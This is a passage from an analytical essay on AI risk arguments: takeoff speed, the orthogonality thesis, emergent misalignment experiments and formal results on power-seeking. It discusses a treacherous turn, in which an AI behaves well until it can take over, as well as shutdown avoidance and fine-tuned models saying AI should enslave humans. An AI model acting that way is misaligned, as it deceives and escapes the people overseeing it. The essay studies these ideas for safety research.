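Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this practice solves the problem. They argue that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI that could take over the world, and nobody will have worked with such an AI before. Their book calls "navigating the gap between before and after" the central difficulty of aligning superintelligence. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review, notes that the two used to argue from a rather sudden takeoff and are now trying to make a broader case.

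Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, but rejects the idea that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He also accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims.

Yudkowsky's own writing mostly supports only the weaker claim. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that the difficulties would all be solvable with 100 years and unlimited retries, but that people are not on course to solve them in time. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he grants that earlier experience helps, but argues that it can help a great deal and still not be enough.

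The post's main example is NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

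Viking 1 is a better parallel for anyone who hopes to repair AI systems as they go. Its engineers built the Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, so nobody could undo the mistake. Repairing an AI system also depends on a working repair mechanism, and a misaligned AI might have reasons to break it.

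The third example shows that a continuous process can still be too fast to correct. In 1940, France expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would have left time to bring up troops. The Germans got through quickly enough to win. Their battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not learn from the first in time to stop the rest. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader describes all three disasters as cases where a system went off course faster than its controllers could correct it.

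Yudkowsky picked failures as his examples, which is reasonable when the aim is to show that prior learning can fall short, but estimating how often projects with a single try fail requires counting the successes as well. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years. Another reader points out that the war was a single try for Germany too, and its plan succeeded.

### What the book's critics dispute

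In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is missing a step. Shlegeris has a good deal of sympathy for the claim that superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after researchers have spent years with fairly powerful AI and watched it do harmful things that nobody intended. The claim in the book's title follows only if none of these differences matters. Shlegeris says that Yudkowsky and Soares believe this but hardly argue for it.

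The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related complaint, quoted in the FOOM discussion, that the book moves from current models to vastly superhuman ones and skips the period in between. In MacAskill's picture, people first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks the book assumes, without saying so, a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and other AI.

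Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book calls present work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, even with extra time and help from near-human-level AI. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that it is sufficient.

Both questions are fair, but they matter for different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies, so they need to be confident that the work will fall short. Someone who claims only that the risk is unacceptable does not need that confidence. Collier and Shlegeris say they would accept this weaker claim. MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent and calls it enormously important.

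People also disagree about how much AI could help. A commenter on Shlegeris's review compared the hope of using AI to finish the job to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris's reply, in effect, is that the path to superintelligence offers many smaller chances to reduce the risk, and most effort should go into using them.

### When capability rises smoothly and the stakes jump

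Suppose a company releases a new version of its AI every month, each 2 percent more capable than the last. Version 40 could not take over the world if it tried, and version 41 could. Capability hardly changes between them, but the worst possible failure goes from an expensive accident to permanent loss of control. In engineering, too, a gradual change in something like temperature can cause a part to fail suddenly. A participant in the FOOM discussion mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because cold seals let hot gas escape.

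Whether practice on version 40 helps with version 41 depends on the fault. If version 41 tends to cheat on hard tasks, version 40 will have almost the same tendency, so people can find it and work on it while they can still recover from a failure. For faults like this, MacAskill, Barak and Collier are right that earlier lessons can remain useful after the stakes cross a threshold.

A system that wants power but acts only when it can win could behave well as version 40, because it would lose, and turn on people as version 41, because it would succeed. A 2 percent improvement would completely change its behaviour, and forty months of good conduct would have given no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this case. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the treacherous turn, and specifically on people having failed to find and fix the same motive in an earlier version, such as version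 15. The AI researcher Sam Marks, quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*, thinks deceptive behaviour may appear before systems are any good at it, which would give people "some chances to iterate".

The line between versions 40 and 41 is also too sharp. Collier argues that no fixed level of intelligence makes a system capable of taking over the world, since that depends on how people and other AI systems respond. The line might move up to version 60 if governments use version 39 to strengthen their defences, or down to version 30 if they let AI run their armies. Developers and the system itself may not know where the line is, so the system could try to take over too early and fail visibly.

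A toy model helps to separate "people learn something" from "people learn enough". Suppose that with no practice at all, version 41 would have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let h be the part of that risk due to faults that cannot show up before the threshold. Each round of failure and repair removes a share r of the rest, and there are n rounds:

risk = h + (0.9 − h)(1 − r)ⁿ

If a round takes six months, a one-year takeoff allows 2 rounds and a twenty-year takeoff allows 40. When h is zero, the risk is as follows.

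| Length of takeoff | Rounds | Each round removes 2% | Each round removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 86% | 73% |
| 5 years | 10 | 74% | 31% |
| 20 years | 40 | 40% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the risk ranges from 86 percent to 1 percent even though every cell has only one critical try. Christiano's objection is in effect that r is well above zero. Yudkowsky's position is roughly that r is small and h is large. If h is 30 percent, the risk in even the most favourable cell rises to 31 percent, and no amount of practice can lower it below 30 percent. Nobody has measured r or h, so near certainty in either direction is hard to justify.

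MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. At four years of progress per year, AI would advance by two years' worth during a six-month repair. AI might also speed up the repairs, and much of the optimists' case depends on that.

So the third claim still holds in a weaker form. There is a first critical try at any speed of progress, but how much risk this adds depends on what people have learned by then. Adamczewski's discontinuity would leave them almost no time to learn, and a smooth takeoff lasting a few months would leave them little more.

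## Orthogonality: can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The worry that a system will behave well until it can win assumes that a very capable system could have a goal people would object to. Bostrom defends this assumption with the orthogonality thesis. Many people doubt the assumption at first because they feel that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also see that covering the Earth with paperclips is pointless.

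Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point stands for a possible agent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom or good character. "Possible" and "in principle" limit the thesis to a claim about which minds could exist, however unlikely anyone is to build them. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

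### Three claims with one name

In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, which may be why people read more into the thesis than Bostrom wrote. At least three different claims go by its name:

- The possibility claim is Bostrom's thesis as stated: for nearly every pairing of ability and goal, a mind with that pairing could exist.
- The no-correlation claim is that intelligence makes no goal more likely than another. In symbols, Pr(goal | intelligence) = Pr(goal).
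- The process claim is that the way people actually build AI leaves goals and ability independent, so developers can make a system far more capable without bringing its goals any closer to what they want.

The possibility claim does not imply the no-correlation claim. Someone could write a book on any subject in any language, but a book on Icelandic sheep farming is much more likely to be in Icelandic than in Swahili. The no-correlation claim does not imply the process claim or that AI is dangerous. If developers managed to give every system, weak or strong, the same harmless goal, goals would be uncorrelated with ability and still harmless.

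The no-correlation claim is also hard to pin down. A probability needs a population to draw from, and nobody has an agreed way to draw at random from all possible minds. (Whether the goals that most possible minds would have tell us anything about likely behaviour is a question for instrumental convergence.)

Suppose that out of a million possible goals for a superintelligence, only one is safe. Skilled developers might give it a dangerous goal 1 percent of the time and careless ones 99 percent of the time, but the possibility claim is true in both cases. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects people.

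So the possibility claim is weak. It rules out the idea that a superintelligence would automatically be good, but it doesn't establish how often one would be bad. The risk argument needs something like the process claim to put a substantial probability on catastrophe, but it doesn't need intelligence and goals to be completely independent. It would be enough if training raised ability more reliably than it got the goal right.

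### A paperclip maximizer and a thermostat

Bostrom's best-known example of a strange goal is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The probabilities represent what the agent knows about the world, and the function U represents its goal. In a paperclip maximizer, U counts paperclips. If someone replaced U with a function that counts people cured of malaria and left the probabilities unchanged, the agent would plan just as skilfully for the new goal. The formula allows accurate probabilities to be combined with a silly U.

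Such an agent could know a lot about ethics. It could write a good essay on why it ought to stop making paperclips, if selling the essay would let it make more of them. This makes the possibility claim very plausible. We can infer much less from it about the process claim, because developers do not build large neural networks with a separate component for U. They train the whole network at once, and nobody can identify the part that contains the goal.

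A thermostat is a harder case for the thesis. Suppose somebody says that its final goal is the long-term flourishing of humanity. The device has a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and a switch, and no part of it represents humanity or flourishing. Assigning it this goal would not change when it turns the heating on and off. Bostrom allows for such cases, noting that complex motivations need memory and that an agent may only "have" a goal if the goal plays a part in its decisions. The corner of the graph where ability is low and goals are complicated is therefore empty.

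A system too weak to represent the idea of human flourishing cannot have promoting it as a goal. This exception to orthogonality is of little use to critics, since a system as weak as a thermostat is no threat. It matters more for how a system develops. A weak system will have simpler dispositions, and its developers have to hope that further training replaces them with the complicated goal once the system can represent it. Orthogonality is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so developers cannot infer from it whether this will happen.

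### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that the risk argument can rely on it. They reconstruct the argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means the general kind that people have, only more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, which does not include questioning the goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

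They also argue that neither meaning of intelligence supports both premises. General intelligence seems to include the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a mind that surpasses people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. Instrumental intelligence avoids this problem but looks harmless. A chess program, however strong, deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone switches it off.

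Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can widen its view that far would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. For the risk argument to work, the program must be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but must apparently be unable to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". This distinction seems arbitrary to them.

The program could have every thought on both lists. The orthogonality thesis only denies that having a thought must motivate the program to act on it. If the program considers caring about something other than Go, it can judge the change only by how many games it will win. A version that cared about people would win fewer, so it rejects the change. Staying switched on would win it more games, so it acts on that thought. Bostrom calls the tendency to reject such changes goal-content integrity. An agent has a reason to keep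 its final goals, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. He lists some exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain.

This reply works for an agent with a single fixed standard. People don't have one, and AI systems may not either. A person who revises a goal is often weighing one desire against another, as when someone who likes cake decides they would rather be thin. A system trained on human writing might have a similar mix of dispositions, which reflection could change a great deal. Müller and Cannon are right that nobody should assume such a system would keep its original goal.

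But goals can also change for the worse. Müller and Cannon think that some arguments favour the view that human extinction is the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept that view. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone, but most people would not find that reassuring.

The risk argument can therefore use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at finding plans that work in a wide range of real situations, including those involving people. There is then no guarantee that a capable system will keep a strange goal. Müller and Cannon grant that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they do not conclude that AI is safe.

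### Would a rational machine be moved by moral truth?

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Some also believe that anyone who fully grasps such a fact is moved to act on it. Kant held a view of this kind, in which better reasoning brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it. If all this is right, a sufficiently rational machine would work out that it ought not to turn people into paperclips, and would stop. David Hume, the usual opponent, thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire.

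Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone can motivate action. A machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might plan very well without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might work in such an alien way that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could be excellent at planning, and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

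These replies protect the possibility claim partly by leaving moral insight out of the definition of intelligence. A realist can accept that definition and still reject the no-correlation claim, because machines that reason well about physics and people may nearly always reason well about ethics too, even if exceptions could exist. Clever people have pursued monstrous goals, so human-level intelligence does not guarantee good ones, but a realist can answer that the human level is not high enough. We have no evidence about superintelligent minds that would settle this.

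Relying on moral truth for safety requires more than moral realism, however. The truth must also motivate the machine, the machine must discover it before doing anything irreversible, and it must favour human survival. Someone who gives realism an 80 percent chance, and each of the other three conditions an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent confident that moral truth will protect us.

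### The house-cleaning robot

Garfinkel disputes the process claim but not the possibility claim. He uses a house-cleaning robot to argue that making a system capable and giving it a goal are often a single process, rather than separate steps where developers might succeed at one and fail at the other.

Suppose developers reward the robot only for removing dust, and it knocks over vases and throws away letters along with the dust on them. It is a bad cleaner, not a brilliant one with the wrong goal, and the developers cannot make it a good one without training it to be careful with vases and letters. By the time the robot cleans houses well, they have already got much of its goal right.

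If AI development generally works like this, a system with a badly wrong goal will usually also be a poor product, and its developers will fix or drop it before it becomes very capable. The process claim would then be false, or at least greatly exaggerated. I. J. Good's machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity, would have to come out of the same kind of training.

How reassuring this is depends on which goals training distinguishes. "Keep the house as the owner would like it" and "get the owner's approval" lead to the same behaviour in almost every house where the developers test the robot. They lead to different behaviour when the robot breaks a vase while nobody is home and could hide the pieces. If training doesn't cover situations like that, it doesn't tie the robot's ability to the right goal in them.

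A model's abilities and its character can also come from different stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it much of its knowledge, and then train it to be a helpful assistant. A company could give the same text-trained model quite a different character in the second stage.

So Garfinkel's point defeats the strong form of the process claim, that goals and ability are independent. A weaker form is still plausible. Training may raise a system's ability in general but determine its goals only for the situations that someone thought to test.

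### Language models and human values

In 2012, Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI that only counts grains of sand than one with a human-like set of values. This is a claim about difficulty, so it doesn't follow from the claim that both kinds of AI are possible. It now looks doubtful, because developers have no obvious way to build a generally capable system that cares only about sand. They do routinely build systems that know a great deal about human values, because human writing is full of them. For example, a language model can explain why it is wrong to read a sister's diary and when it might be justified.

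An agent can understand values without being moved by them. A con artist, for example, has to understand what a victim hopes for and fears. Because language models learn a description of what people value, developers no longer need to write out a complete one, but they still have to get the system to act on what it has learned in all the situations that matter.

### Emergent misalignment

Some experiments measure how training a model in one area affects its behavior in another. They use fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a small set of examples. The best-known are in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), who first released their results in February 2025.

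Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers. On eight such questions, 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

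The 20 percent figure probably overstates how often the model goes wrong in general, because the researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the same researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them but did not show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. The effect even appeared after training on lists of numbers, such as 666 and 911, written by a model that had been told to be evil, although the training data did not include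 that instruction. It was strongest when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

Later work has tried to explain why the change spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of internal patterns that represent a kind of character and were already in the model before fine-tuning. It reports that blocking these patterns during fine-tuning prevents the broad misalignment, and that adding them to an untouched model produces it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broadly misaligned models with models misaligned only in the area of the training data. They could produce the narrow kind by adding a term to the training objective, but the broad kind fitted the training data better and was more robust.

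A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well is therefore possible, though ordinary training may well not produce it. The possibility claim holds in this case, but the strong form of the process claim does not. Values seem to be linked, and training that changes one can change others.

This could help developers or hurt them. If good values come in bundles too, nobody has to train each one separately. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiments, discussed this possibility with Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. On the other hand, a fault in one corner of the training data can spread to places where nobody thought to look. (How much harm a small error in a system's values would do is a separate question.)

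### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result. They also trained 12 open models, which anyone can download, twice each, and only 2 of them showed the effect both times. Those 2 models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In 5 of the 7 runs where the effect appeared, they could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on a much smaller model.

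Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they computed

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20 to 60 percent is a shift of 0.5, half of the worst possible increase. The table shows the average shift for each model, along with the change in its scores on standard ability tests and in the share of its answers that made sense.

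| Model | Average shift | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

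Four of the six most affected models behaved clearly worse while their ability stayed almost unchanged. Because much the same ability went with different conduct, this is evidence from real systems for the possibility claim. The evidence is modest, since the models also gave more muddled answers and Domingues and colleagues could score only the coherent ones. They found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, below Schreiber and Goldstein's threshold. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual design, which their fine-tuning method could only partly adjust.

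A single overall rate can also hide what has changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, but still increased discrimination.

Other work suggests that the effect can be reversed but may return. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed cures that reduced or removed the effect on the usual questions, and found that it could come back when a prompt resembled the training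 data.

The training conditions are also artificial. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions the objection that training on narrow data alone is a poor stand-in for full training. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure code. But the effect is not limited to one training method, since Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it after reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

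None of these experiments shows a model adopting a new final goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that gives villainous answers when asked about ruling the world differs from a paperclip maximizer, which would do everything to achieve one goal. The experiments are better evidence about how training shapes behaviour than about which goals a superintelligence would have.

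### Does takeoff speed change any of this?

The truth of the possibility claim does not depend on takeoff speed, since the claim concerns only which minds could exist, but its effect on the probability of catastrophe probably does. If the claim were false, no superintelligence could have a bad goal, however quickly it arrived. Since it is very likely true, it adds more to the probability of catastrophe under a sudden takeoff, which leaves people less time to correct a bad goal.

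If the no-correlation claim is about all possible minds, it does not depend on takeoff speed either, though nobody knows how to test that version. If it is about the systems people build, it depends on how they build them, and so raises the same issues as the process claim.

Takeoff speed could well affect the process claim. The cleaning robot acquires its good goal over many rounds in which somebody sees a broken vase and changes the training. A slow takeoff allows such rounds at every level of ability. In a sudden takeoff, a system might improve itself or get far more hardware overnight, and its ability would grow without anybody checking how it behaves in situations it could not reach before. A sudden jump might also come from a new method of building AI, and then we might learn little about the result from the experiments on language models.

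The process claim is therefore more likely to be true under a sudden takeoff. It could still be true under slow progress, because the rounds of correction only remove faults that people notice. Customers will complain if a robot breaks vases, but not if it hides the pieces well, so the hiding could survive years of ordinary use.

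## Instrumental convergence: why most goals make power useful

Even if nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence, Bostrom thinks people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do, because very different goals often call for the same means. Someone who doesn't know where a traveller is going can still guess that the traveller would like money and a working car. Similarly, a machine that computes the decimals of pi and a machine that makes paperclips both need energy, and both stop making progress if someone switches them off.

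### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, when he claimed that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include surviving, keeping the same goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file their taxes without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

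Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He lists five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent that keeps its present final goals will do more to achieve them.
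- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power help with almost any project.

Power is not on the list, but later writers treat most of these items as forms of it.

Bostrom qualifies most of these instrumental goals. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal carries on. Intelligence can use more resources than its benefits justify. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

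He also argues that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. If each check had even a small downside, the agent would eventually stop.

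### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Both Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad object to this step. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad separates three claims, which can go by simpler names than the ones he gives them:

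- The usefulness claim: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

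Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Premise 4 of the classic argument is only the usefulness claim, that most final goals make power useful. To reach a catastrophe, the argument needs something much closer to the catastrophic pursuit claim. Even the usefulness claim leaves a philosophical question open. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and casts doubt on whether the existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence.

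### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace the informal argument with proofs. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal policies do under most reward functions.

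In their main example, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never go back. Each room has a top spot and a bottom spot. In the right room, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay only in the bottom spot and must step back down whenever it visits the top one. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever.

They define the power of a state s as

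POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent can earn from s by acting optimally. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent's reward is a single draw, which averages 1/2. In the right room, the agent can stay in the better of two spots, whose reward averages 2/3. The left room falls in between, at about 7/12 for a very patient agent, because the agent can collect a high reward from the top spot only every other step.

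These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If only the shutdown state carried a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and check what most of the shuffled versions favour. Suppose an agent could stay forever in any of three states, shutdown and two others, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With a thousand such states, shutdown is the best state in only one of every thousand arrangements.

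The proof for the two rooms pairs each arrangement of rewards with the one made by swapping the rewards of the two top spots and those of the two bottom spots. If the left room is better in one arrangement, the right room is better in its pair, so the left room can never be better in a majority of arrangements. In some pairs, the right room is better in both arrangements. For example, suppose the top spots are worth 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and the bottom spots are worth nothing. A patient agent averages 0.5 on the left and 0.8 on the right. After the swap, it averages 0.4 on the left and 1 on the right.

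The same reasoning applies to *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts kill the player. Dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, the best policy under most reward functions avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

These results cover optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The results also depend on patience, since an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward and is just as likely to go left as right. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet understand when power-seeking in their sense would disempower anyone else. Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance matters mostly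 in a system that is already doing harm. It explains why people might not be able to stop such a system, but gives little reason to expect that one will exist.

### A randomly generated agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, of which there are at least three. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's power at any point in the tree is the set of lotteries it can reach from there.

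Tarsney defines a random agent to represent ignorance about an AI's goals. The agent maximizes expected utility, flips a coin when two options are equally good, and gets its utilities from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must not change how probable they are. No region of possible utility functions can have zero probability. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero.

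In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another because it offers everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. Suppose one café offers coffee and tea, and the café next door offers coffee, tea and juice. If each drink is equally likely to be a customer's favourite, a third of customers want juice and go next door. The rest have no reason to prefer either café, so if they flip a coin, two thirds of all customers end up next door.

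Interiority is a stronger condition, which holds when every lottery available from the weaker position lies strictly inside the set available from the stronger one. From the stronger position, the agent can then shift a little probability in any direction. If the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, for example, the stronger one might also let the agent move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another gains from this flexibility. Tarsney proves that, under interiority, a random agent chooses the stronger position with probability 1.

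Some of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals follows from these results. An agent that no longer exists gets a single lottery over outcomes, which it could also have had by staying alive and doing nothing, so survival leaves it with at least as many options as death. Free information never shrinks an agent's options, since it can ignore what it learns. This is close to a theorem of I. J. Good. Tarsney thinks the case for acquiring resources is weaker, because it has to assume that resources help with every goal.

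Agents may also accept risks to gain power. Suppose an agent can settle for a weak position Y or try for a strong position X, with a probability p of ending up with a bad outcome instead. It will try if

p < (u(X) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(bad))

where u is its expected utility. If X is worth 0.9, Y is worth 0.6 and the bad outcome is worth nothing, the agent accepts any risk below one in three. If X is worth only 0.61, it accepts at most about 1.6 percent. Under interiority the limit is always above zero, but it can be tiny.

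### Two options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority rarely hold in practice, because nearly every real choice closes off something. A looser definition allows outcomes to be relabelled, as Turner and colleagues do, so that an agent's power depends on how much it can control, not on which outcomes it controls. With relabelling, inclusion makes a random agent at least as likely to choose the stronger position, and interiority makes it strictly more likely to do so.

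No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents choose. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes, and three are enough. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. Option B lets the agent pick one outcome to get a probability of 3/5 and gives the other two 1/5 each.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Best result with A | Best result with B |
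|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent with one outcome to avoid prefers A, which works like a veto, while an agent with one outcome to aim for prefers B. Shuffling the utilities changes which outcome the agent wants to avoid or reach, but not which option it prefers. Knowing that all outcomes are treated symmetrically therefore doesn't tell us whether an agent will choose A or B.

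More generally, let the worst outcome be worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one m. Option A then gives (1 + m)/2 and B gives (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers A whenever m is above 1/3. If all three utilities are independent random numbers from 0 to 1, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between the worst and the best, and two thirds of agents choose A. If most agents care about just one outcome, B wins. Nobody can say which of the two gives "more power" in a sense that predicts behaviour without knowing something about the agents' goals. (Tarsney's results predict more about agents that could gain almost complete control.)

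### Why random goals can also favour staying put

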